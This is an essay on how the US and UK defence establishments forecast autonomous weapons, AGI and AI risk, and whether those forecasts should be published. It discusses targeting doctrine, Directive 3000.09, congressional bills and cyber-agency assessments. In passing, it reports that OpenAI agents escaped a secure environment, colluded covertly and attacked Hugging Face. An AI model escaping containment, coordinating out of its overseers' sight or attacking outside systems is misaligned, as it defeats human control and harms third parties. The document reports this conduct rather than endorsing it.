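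The Pentagon has mixed forecasts with plans. In April 2026 it approved a new doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's statement that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This could be a prediction about rivals, a prediction about technology or notice of a plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that senior officials have similarly said the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

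A policy of following rivals is defensible, but it gives officials who want a weapon a reason to exaggerate how close rivals are to having one. A ministry could reduce this risk by asking people with no stake in the weapon to estimate what rivals will do, and by deciding in advance how strong the evidence must be before it responds.

Scoring the ministry's forecasts about rivals together with those about its own decisions would also make its average misleading. It could do badly on ten forecasts about rivals, then raise its average by forecasting ten of its own purchases and making them. Forecasts of the ministry's decisions should come from outsiders, or at least not count towards its record.

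### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term", because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and between kinds of warfare. A commander can exercise human judgement without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon and then letting it choose its targets. A forecast that American forces will keep "appropriate human judgement" until 2030 is therefore almost certain to come true, whether or not anyone approves each attack.

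An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. If engineers substantially change its algorithms or intended targets, it may need both approvals again, which could be a burden for software that changes every few weeks.

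Many weapons don't need this review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against incoming weapons, and systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. For the remaining weapons, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

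It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A forecaster who wanted a base rate would have no approvals to count for the first seven years and would not know how many weapons had been eligible.

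### The revision and the 2027 defence bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for faster adoption of AI throughout national security. The Pentagon seems not to have publicly announced a new version by early December. It may be late, or it may have finished the update and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Outsiders forecasting what the Pentagon will authorise are therefore using rules that may already be out of date.

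The memorandum gives some idea of what the new rules could allow. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that attacks unless an operator stops it would seem to qualify. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote a January strategy by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A week after the president's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about rewriting the rules quickly, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

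Congress has drafted its own rules for the 2027 defence bill. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate committee's version is much stricter. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate version would write the existing review into law and require that operators be able to intervene and take manual control. It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a central database of failures and near misses.

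Those records would help settle forecasts about whether a person or a machine chose a target. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text doesn't mention the waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The text also relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose funding would be cut by two-thirds under this year's budget request.

Congress had not agreed a final bill by early December. The House vote in July was close, at 216 to 212, and the Senate has not voted on its own bill, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If they fail, both bills expire on 3 January 2027. Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that members were still arguing on 5 December over other parts of the bill, including military cooperation with Israel.

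Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees in January. Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, co-wrote the bill that its rules for autonomous weapons are largely based on. The stricter rules could easily return in 2027 even if this bill fails. Any estimate of what the Pentagon will authorise by 2030 has to allow for Congress passing a law the Pentagon doesn't want.

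### Talks at the United Nations

A treaty could stop several countries at once from authorising such weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN agreement, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations had called for a ban, which the United States did not support. International bodies still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons.

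The convention works by consensus, so a country that wants to build autonomous weapons can block a ban on them. That makes a binding ban by this route unlikely by 2030. Governments can agree on weaker texts more easily. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it doesn't stop any of them from fielding a weapon.

### A worked example

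Suppose that an analyst wants the chance that American forces will field the drone from the invented sentences by the end of 2030. The drone has to work, the Pentagon has to authorise it, and somebody has to pay for it. The analyst could multiply three invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

> Chance of fielding = technical readiness × authorisation × funding
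>
> 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

The result is 28 per cent. The next table shows how it would change if one factor became certain while the others stayed the same.

| New information | Chance of fielding |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| The drone will definitely work | 35% |
| The money is guaranteed | 40% |
| The Pentagon will authorise it | 56% |
| The Pentagon will refuse | 0% |

Authorisation is the most important factor and the one the ministry controls. Under the published directive, everyone who can approve the drone or waive the review works for the Pentagon, although the president or Congress could overrule them. Congress decides the funding. The Pentagon can make technical readiness more likely by paying for research, but it can't guarantee that a sensor will distinguish a tank from a tractor.

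If the ministry published only the overall 28 per cent chance of fielding the drone, readers could not tell whether it doubted the technology or its own willingness to use it. It would do better to publish the conditional forecast of a 56 per cent chance of fielding if it authorises the drone, and to state its authorisation policy separately.

The example can also include a policy of following rivals. Suppose that there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival fields such a drone first, and that the Pentagon would then authorise its own with a probability of 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent otherwise:

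> Authorisation: (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.5
>
> Fielding if a rival goes first: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.39
>
> Fielding if no rival does: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.11

The overall chance is still 28 per cent, but it now depends heavily on what the rival does. Congress would probably also spend more freely if the rival went first. If that raised the chance of funding from 70 to 90 per cent, the 39 per cent would rise to 50. The 70 and 20 per cent chances of authorisation are estimates of how the Pentagon would react, and a new defence secretary could quickly change both.

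### What outsiders can watch

Budgets are the easiest sign to find, but a request is much weaker evidence than an appropriation. For 2027 the administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production. It put the request in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's ordinary spending bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, but the first is more than eight times the second. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large reconciliation bill for defence would probably not go ahead, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

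Myers (2026) explains in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money for the Autonomous Warfare Command was supposed to come from that bill. The Pentagon was announcing firm dates for the command while its funding was collapsing. Anyone who judged the command's chance of success only by the Pentagon's enthusiasm would have been too confident.

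Approvals and waivers are better evidence of authorisation. The Pentagon has to report both to Congress's defence committees, but outsiders rarely see them. A waiver would be especially informative because it would suggest that commanders wanted the weapon soon. The absence of approvals would show much less, since so many weapons are exempt.

Contracts can also show what a ministry wants to be free to do. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. This suggests the Pentagon wanted to keep that option, though not that it had a particular weapon ready.

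Exercises show whether a weapon works outside a laboratory. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project to set up the new command, wrote in October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in large numbers. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, but their letter gave no start date for operational testing. In an exercise, it matters whether the other side jams the drones and whether an operator approves each target.

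Official targets also need careful reading. The US Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. Fires are artillery, rockets and missiles, so the phrase could describe a launcher that drives itself into position and then shoots where a person tells it to.

Battlefield use is the strongest evidence, but it often arrives last. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* quotes Kateryna Bondar, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, as saying in late November that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise. Both sides in Ukraine have strong reasons to want drones that don't need a radio link, so their slow progress is a good reason not to put technical readiness at 100 per cent.

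### British spending on drones and AI

Britain's 2026 Defence Investment Plan shows how little a budget may reveal about autonomy. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, lists £5 billion for drones, over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web. Drones and AI together make up a little over 3 per cent of the plan's £298 billion of spending over four years. The group's figures need some care, because it describes a rise in annual defence spending from £54 billion to £80 billion as 27 per cent, when in cash terms it is 48 per cent.

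None of these totals separates drones that a person flies from drones that choose their own targets. The plan provides an initial £300 million for an armed, jet-powered drone to accompany crewed aircraft and carry extra missiles. The budget line would look the same whether the drone needed a pilot's consent for every shot or for none.

The Ministry of Defence says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars calls this requirement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, since the requirement would presumably rule out a weapon that nobody supervised at all, but it would be nearly useless as a resolution criterion. "No intention" describes only what ministers want now, so a British forecast for 2030 would have to include the chance that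 they change their minds.

### Command systems and nuclear weapons

The Digital Targeting Web may matter more for autonomous command than for autonomous weapons. General Sir Richard Barrons, a co-author of the government's Strategic Defence Review, told MPs he regretted the word "targeting", because the web is "the architecture of command and control now". He described AI that ranks targets and allocates them to weapons, "supervised by clever people". This would be autonomous command if those people only watched the system, rather than approving each order it drafted. The plan puts spending on the web and the ministry's wider digital systems at £17 billion between 2030 and 2035, so ministers presumably expect the software to work.

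The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a similar future change, from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon said in response to the report that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both could be true, because the Pentagon's response is about current practice. But the quoted passages give no date for the change, and a forecast would need one.

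Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that chooses targets and sends them to human gun crews might never need senior review. Once such software is in service, a commander might make it autonomous by changing a setting. Outsiders would find this change harder to see than a new weapon, because there would be no new budget line and nothing to photograph.

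Limits on AI have been clearer in nuclear command. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep human control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Senate's draft would put part of this pledge into American law by banning AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Forecasters would therefore have to specify whether "AI in nuclear command" meant launching a weapon, choosing its target or warning of an attack.

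A probability, however uncertain, would be useful for a rival's nuclear forces, but a ministry should state a policy for its own. If it published a 2 per cent chance that it would let AI launch a nuclear weapon by 2035, the public would reasonably ask why it had not ruled this out.

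## What the United States and Britain already publish

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its staff that AI-enabled warfare and weapons development "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". This prediction has a rough date but no event that anyone could check, so historians in 2036 could disagree about whether it came true. The sentence also uses "will" instead of giving a probability, and it doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

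Most official documents about AI and defence include only one or two of the four basic parts of a forecast: event, date, probability and confidence. Britain's cyber security agency, rather than either country's defence ministry, has come closest to publishing all four.

### What section 1535 asks for

House and Senate negotiators released the final text of the 2026 defence authorisation act on 7 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The act became law on 18 December. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must produce the findings for the January report.

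According to AGORA's copy of the section, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly chair the committee. The second-in-command of each armed service also has a seat, as do the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller, who controls the budget, and the chief AI officer. The list does not include the under secretary for policy, who normally has to approve each new autonomous weapon twice, and it reserves no seat for an outside scientist or anyone with a record in forecasting. The defence secretary can add other people. A committee this senior can move money and rewrite training, but its members are unlikely to spend much time on whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20 or 35 per cent.

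The law gives the committee six duties, of which the most relevant here is to analyse "the forecasted trajectory" of AI models and other technologies that could lead to AGI, "across multiple time horizons". In this law a time horizon is a period ahead, such as five or ten years, and is unrelated to METR's measure of the same name. The technologies include the most advanced current models, AI agents, new chip designs and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain.

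The wording doesn't specify whose forecast the committee should analyse, so the committee could make its own or summarise what companies and think tanks have already predicted. It could also write a page on each technology without giving a date. A sentence such as "frontier models may approach AGI within the current planning period" would probably satisfy the law, which doesn't require probabilities, confidence levels or resolution criteria. The same section does require "measurable goals" to guide the Pentagon's spending.

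Another duty is to assess what rivals are working towards, including any attempt to build AGI. This duty is the most likely to rely on secret intelligence.

The deputy secretary has to send the report to Congress's defence committees in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, and make the unclassified part public. The law doesn't specify which findings belong in the unclassified part, so the Pentagon could put every date in the annex and publish a general essay. The 31 January deadline applies only to delivery to Congress, because the law sets no separate date for public release.

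The committee expires on 31 December 2027, and the law requires only one report from it, so a forecast in January might not be followed by another. If the Pentagon put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30 per cent and privately raised it to 60 per cent a year later, section 1535 would not require anyone to tell the public.

### Senator Banks's questions

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) contains the full letter. Banks wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before, and that nobody knew whether AI would come to match people quickly or slowly, so the Pentagon should prepare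 for both.

Banks suggested that the committee study six subjects: China's progress and its most important developers, what Chinese officials believe about AGI, whether AI that improves AI could give one country a lasting lead, how American and Chinese security practices compare, how China might sabotage American AI development, and how to find a secret data centre.

Most of his questions are about the present. For example, he asked for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Outsiders have published their own estimates. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, The Cipher Brief reported that some assessments put the best open Chinese models three to six months behind, while Epoch AI's estimate was closer to seven. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the site that China also runs models it hasn't released, so the real gap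 could be smaller or larger. An official estimate would be most useful if it covered those models, but covering them might also make the Pentagon want to keep it secret.

Banks came closest to asking about forecasts when he asked how well the Pentagon could predict, before Chinese models were released, what they would be able to do. The Pentagon could answer with a score if, before each big Chinese release, its analysts wrote down the probability that the new model would beat a named American one on each of five tests. Five releases would give 25 forecasts to score, probably within a year or two. Errors in forecasts about the same model would be correlated, but the record would still be much better than none.

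He also asked for a staff-level briefing within 60 days (by 2 May). The public learns nothing from such a briefing unless somebody releases it.

### Whether the committee has met

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material as of 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met. They didn't think this was necessarily a bad sign, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. But outsiders have little information until the report arrives.

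There are practical reasons to expect a thin report. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the deadline. Congress gave it no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy members will pass the job to subordinates, who will write something that meets the legal requirements and leave the difficult disagreements for later. They are more hopeful about the eleven months between the report and the committee's expiry, when members could update their findings, but think Congress will have to push members to do so.

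The Pentagon's AI chief, who is entitled by law to a seat on the committee, had a good opportunity to mention it at a House hearing on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions neither the committee nor AGI. The committee may still have existed, since the hearing covered the Pentagon's whole science and technology programme.

Stanley also wrote that two Pentagon software systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's official platform for advanced AI had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. He wrote that the question was no longer whether AI worked in war but how to extend it to over three million users. He described past use and future plans, but gave no estimate of what AI would be able to do by the time those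 three million people had it.

### What the Harrigan amendment would add

The amendment that Representative Pat Harrigan offered to the 2027 defence bill goes further than section 1535 in requiring dates. The text from the House Rules Committee would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's AI chief, with a dedicated group of analysts to follow progress in China and other rival countries. The analysts would write a classified assessment of rivals' military AI at least once a year and keep a classified database of Chinese programmes. The database would include "assessed capability timelines", meaning estimates of when each programme would reach particular capabilities.

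The Pentagon would report to the two armed services committees within 180 days of the bill becoming law, again within another 180 days, and then every year. The annual reports would fix one of the worst weaknesses of section 1535 by letting legislators compare each year's findings with the last. The Pentagon would also have to set benchmarks for the work and explain any that it missed.

The amendment would also require at least half of the technical staff to have graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent professional experience. Some would spend 90 days or more working at AI companies. Generals, admirals and senior civilians would take a course covering the "projected trajectory" of AGI.

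But Harrigan's amendment wouldn't require the Pentagon to publish any of this. The yearly report would have a classified annex, which implies that the rest could be unclassified, but the amendment lacks section 1535's instruction to make the unclassified part public. Congress could easily combine the amendment's yearly reports with section 1535's duty to publish. The amendment isn't law, and its chances depend on the unfinished defence bill.

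### American judgements about China

The US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, and the edition of 18 March 2026 featured AI prominently. According to The Cipher Brief, the agencies judged that China "is the most capable competitor in this field" and described a Chinese strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

The 2030 date is China's target, not an American forecast of when China will overtake the United States. The quoted judgements give no probability that China will meet it, and "most influential" would be hard to measure. The agencies could turn this into a forecast by choosing a public index of AI models and giving the probability that a Chinese model will top it on 31 December 2030. They would also need a rule for models that China keeps secret.

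The Pentagon has been more willing to forecast nuclear weapons. In the public version of its 2024 annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, it estimated that China would have more than 1,000 operational nuclear warheads by 2030. The estimate gives a number and a date for some of the most closely guarded weapons in the world. It doesn't include a probability, and counting warheads is easier than forecasting AGI, partly because satellites can photograph missile silos. Still, after publishing that figure, the Pentagon can't easily argue that estimates of a rival's military power by a given date are always too sensitive to release.

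Governments can also publish comparisons when they can test a rival's product themselves. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. This answers Banks's question about the gap for only one model and one skill. Publishing the finding put no agent or telephone tap at risk, because the evidence came from running the model.

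The White House has been less open about its tests. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but did not release it publicly. A Pentagon forecast based on that framework would be as hard for outsiders to check as one that used Harrigan's internal definitions.

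### British measurements

Britain publishes a lot about what AI can do now. The AI Security Institute released its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025, based on two years of government tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a picture of what the most advanced systems "can and cannot currently do". techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises some of the findings. The best systems matched or beat human experts in several areas. Companies had improved the safeguards on their models, but protection varied a lot between developers. AI systems were also getting better at skills they would need to act on their own, including some related to copying themselves.

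Forecasters need measurements like these as a starting point. They are harder to dismiss than a company's claims because they come from the government's own tests. But a ministry that wants a forecast for 2030 has to extend the trends itself.

In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the government's thinking. This is a poor distinction if "speculation" includes any statement about the future. The factsheet says the government is preparing for "the possibility of rapid transformative impacts" on society and national security, so somebody must have judged that possibility large enough to prepare for. Publishing a probability would let other people see that judgement and argue with it.

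### The AI Security Institute's letter

The AI Security Institute went beyond measurement in its four-page letter to Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. The institute lists its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, as the authors. 10 Downing Street said that the Prime Minister had asked for publication, and the letter was on the government's website the next day. An expert warning can therefore be published very quickly when a minister wants the public to see it.

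Its best-known sentence is a conditional warning that AI's abilities "could" outrun people's ability to control it "on the current course". If the government persuaded AI companies to slow down and nobody lost control of anything, the warning would be neither right nor wrong, because the course would have changed. A conditional warning is reasonable in advice to a Prime Minister, who needs to know what happens if he does nothing. But nobody could score it without a definition, written in advance, of what counts as staying on the current course.

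In their letter, the directors are firmer about the present. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes their statement that AI self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes a passage Burnham read to MPs, in which the directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the use of AI to build AI would go.

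According to one account of the letter, by the business news site Inc. Russia, it warned that this use of AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. The site also said the directors listed three things that could slow progress: shortages of computing power, shortages of training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors acknowledged that many of their figures came from the companies' own internal evaluations.

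Those figures could easily support a proper forecast. According to Inc. Russia, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, compared with about half a day's work at the start of the year. An invented forecast could use the first measure:

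> There is a 65 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2027, Anthropic will report that its models do most of the work on at least half of its research tasks.

Anthropic might stop publishing the figure or change how it counts, so the criteria would have to cover both cases. But the institute could score this forecast in little more than a year, and the result would help readers decide how much to trust the institute's longer-term warnings.

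The AI Security Institute published a longer explanation alongside the letter. Its *Technical primer* says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up, and it aims to explain what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. A list of such evidence would be a useful part of a complete forecast.

The institute belongs to the science department, however, so even a full set of probabilities from it would not be a Ministry of Defence forecast. It also would not cover when a foreign army will delegate targeting to software.

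### The armed forces' own statements

The Chief of the Defence Staff's speech in June, the text of which the Ministry of Defence released, is a good guide to how the armed forces talk about AI in public. The Chief admitted to perhaps being swayed by the "AI doomsters" and to secretly hoping that progress would reach a limit. The Chief also acknowledged that the sceptics might be right and that "none of us know for sure what's going to happen next".

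The speaker then argued that the armed forces should adopt today's AI tools now, without a forecast, because those tools could already transform warfare even if progress stopped. The argument is sound within limits, since a decision that is right whether AI advances quickly or stalls doesn't require a probability.

Many defence decisions have effects that last much longer. In the same speech, the speaker complained about "incredibly long capital cycles" and gave engines as an example. A ministry that orders an aircraft engine to last for decades is assuming something about how AI will change air combat in that time, even if nobody writes the assumption down. *Global Strategic Trends*, the Ministry of Defence's study of the world to 2055, covers a long enough period but gives no probabilities for its five routes.

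### Loss of control and the National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the British government's published list of emergencies that could hit the country. It seems a natural place to publish a probability, because it scores acute risks, such as a pandemic, for likelihood and impact. It doesn't give these scores to chronic risks, which build up over years.

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered on 25 February that all risks in the register were under review, but didn't say whether these scenarios would be included. In the answer, reprinted by Parallel Parliament, he said that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it. Loss-of-control scenarios were in another document,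 the science department's AI risk register. He didn't say how likely they were or whether the public could read that document.

Calling AI a chronic risk makes sense for slow changes, such as the loss of skills as people rely on machines. The label fits loss of control less well, since that could happen in a week. If the government moved loss of control to the list of acute risks, it would have to define the event and estimate its likelihood, as it does for pandemics. Choosing the scenario would be difficult, because an AI agent has already broken out of a test and attacked one company, while an AI that no government can stop might never exist.

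### The cyber agency's published forecast

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The forecast uses the official probability yardstick and prints it near the start. NCSC analysts combined secret intelligence with academic work and information from industry, then released the judgements without the sources. One judgement was that fully automated, advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely to 2027", which means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent on the yardstick.

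| Document | Event | Date | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | AI redefines military affairs | "Over the next decade" | None; "will" | None |
| US threat assessment, March 2026 (as reported) | China becomes the leading AI power | 2030, China's target | None | None |
| *Global Strategic Trends*, 2024 | Five routes to a new world order | By 2055 | None | None |
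| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | Mainly current abilities | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Answer on the National Risk Register, February 2026 | Loss of control of AI | None | None | None |
| Chief of the Defence Staff, June 2026 | None defined | "A year or two" | None | "None of us know for sure" |
| AI Security Institute letter, November 2026 | AI outruns human control | None in the main warning | "Could" | "Highly uncertain" |
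| NCSC assessment, May 2025 | Fully automated, advanced cyber attacks | "To 2027" | "Unlikely" | None |

The NCSC also states the condition for its forecast. It sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lag or stay the same. With two assessments in 16 months, the NCSC has begun a series. The earlier one, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, judged in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years.

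The government also used the yardstick in a national security assessment of ecosystem collapse, which it published in January 2026. Officials evidently think such language is suitable for public reports and for subjects other than cyber attacks.

The NCSC's forecasts still have faults that a defence ministry should avoid. Five of its six key judgements in 2025 contain the words "almost certainly", and they mostly describe trends that had already begun, so hardly anyone would have disputed them. Readers learn much more from the judgement about fully automated attacks, because informed people could disagree with it, but it appears only in the body of the text.

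It is also hard to tell whether the event has happened. "To 2027" could mean up to the start or the end of that year. In July 2026 AI agents inside OpenAI escaped from a supposedly secure environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott and colleagues report that the agents had been communicating and working together. If no person directed them, the attack was probably automated from end to end. The NCSC didn't publish a definition of "advanced", so it is unclear whether the attack qualifies. The agency may also have meant only attacks started by criminals or hostile states.

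If "unlikely" is read as 30 per cent, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49 if the Hugging Face attack counts and 0.09 if nothing like it counts before the deadline. The assessment also included a prediction, without a probability, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", which looks wrong if the July attack counts.

More recently the NCSC has warned that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years, according to The Straits Times. The warning specifies an event and a timeframe, but "should be prepared" is consistent with a 5 per cent chance or a 60 per cent one. A hospital deciding how much to spend on backup systems would want to know the probability.

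## Whether the public has a claim to see the forecasts

The democratic argument for publication has four premises:

1. The dates and probabilities bear on budgets, treaties and civil preparation.
2. A government owes its reasons to the people who pay for these choices and live with the results.
3. The ministry's own estimate adds something that public forecasts lack.
4. The harm of releasing the estimate does not outweigh the public's claim to it.

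Anyone who accepts all four premises should want the ministry to publish its forecasts. But someone committed to democracy could reject any of these premises, and they are more plausible for some forecasts than for others.

### Whether the dates change any decision

Suppose that backup systems for a group of hospitals cost £20 million and would prevent £200 million of losses in a major AI-powered attack. On cost alone, they are worth buying if the attack is likely enough:

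> Break-even probability = cost ÷ loss prevented = 20 ÷ 200 = 10 per cent

Hospitals can't learn from the NCSC's warning about such an attack whether the chance is above or below 10 per cent. Hospital managers have no security clearance, nor do most people who run councils and water companies. A secret forecast therefore can't guide most civil preparation, though it can guide the defence budget, because the officials who write the budget can read it.

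By the same calculation, a forecast matters less when it wouldn't change the decision. If the estimate rose from 2 to 4 per cent, the hospitals would still do nothing. The date of AGI also matters little to a decision that is right whenever AGI arrives, which is how the Chief of the Defence Staff defended adopting today's AI tools.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note that General Stanley McChrystal's report on the war in Afghanistan did not explicitly address whether a surge of troops would improve the chances of success by enough to justify its cost. This omission matters because even the best available option may not be worth taking. They call vague probabilities in national security decisions "both common and deliberate".

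Legislators already let dates shape what they ask for, even when nobody gives a source for them. In the Lords exchange of 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger, who thought superintelligence was a couple of years away, asked when ministers would regulate. Lord Ranger, who had declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of AI businesses, said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045 and asked how small AI companies could win government contracts. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, he gave no source for his dates and nobody asked him for one. Lord Leong told him he was "absolutely right", though probably about the small companies.

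Lord Ranger may have been thinking of a survey median. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But forecasts spread very widely around the median. A panel surveyed three months after the debate gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. If the probability is spread evenly between those years, AGI has about a 14 per cent chance of arriving from 2040 to 2045, which is far too low to support the claim that "most experts" expect it then.

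In the same exchange, Lord Tarassenko asked for a group of experts to study progress towards superintelligence. Lord Leong replied that the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months. Both Lord Tarassenko and Lord Markham, who wanted a national forecast, had asked about the future and were told what the government was already doing.

### What a government owes the people who pay

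The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska sets out the usual case for openness in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). Citizens appoint a government to act for them, much as a client appoints an agent. They are entitled to know what it does, even if they don't suspect wrongdoing, because, in Jeremy Waldron's words, "it is their business conducted in their name".

But citizens may also want things that a government can do only in secret. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who says that this conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". To limit the secrecy, Thompson and Amy Gutmann proposed that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding something. Citizens can then decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details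 later.

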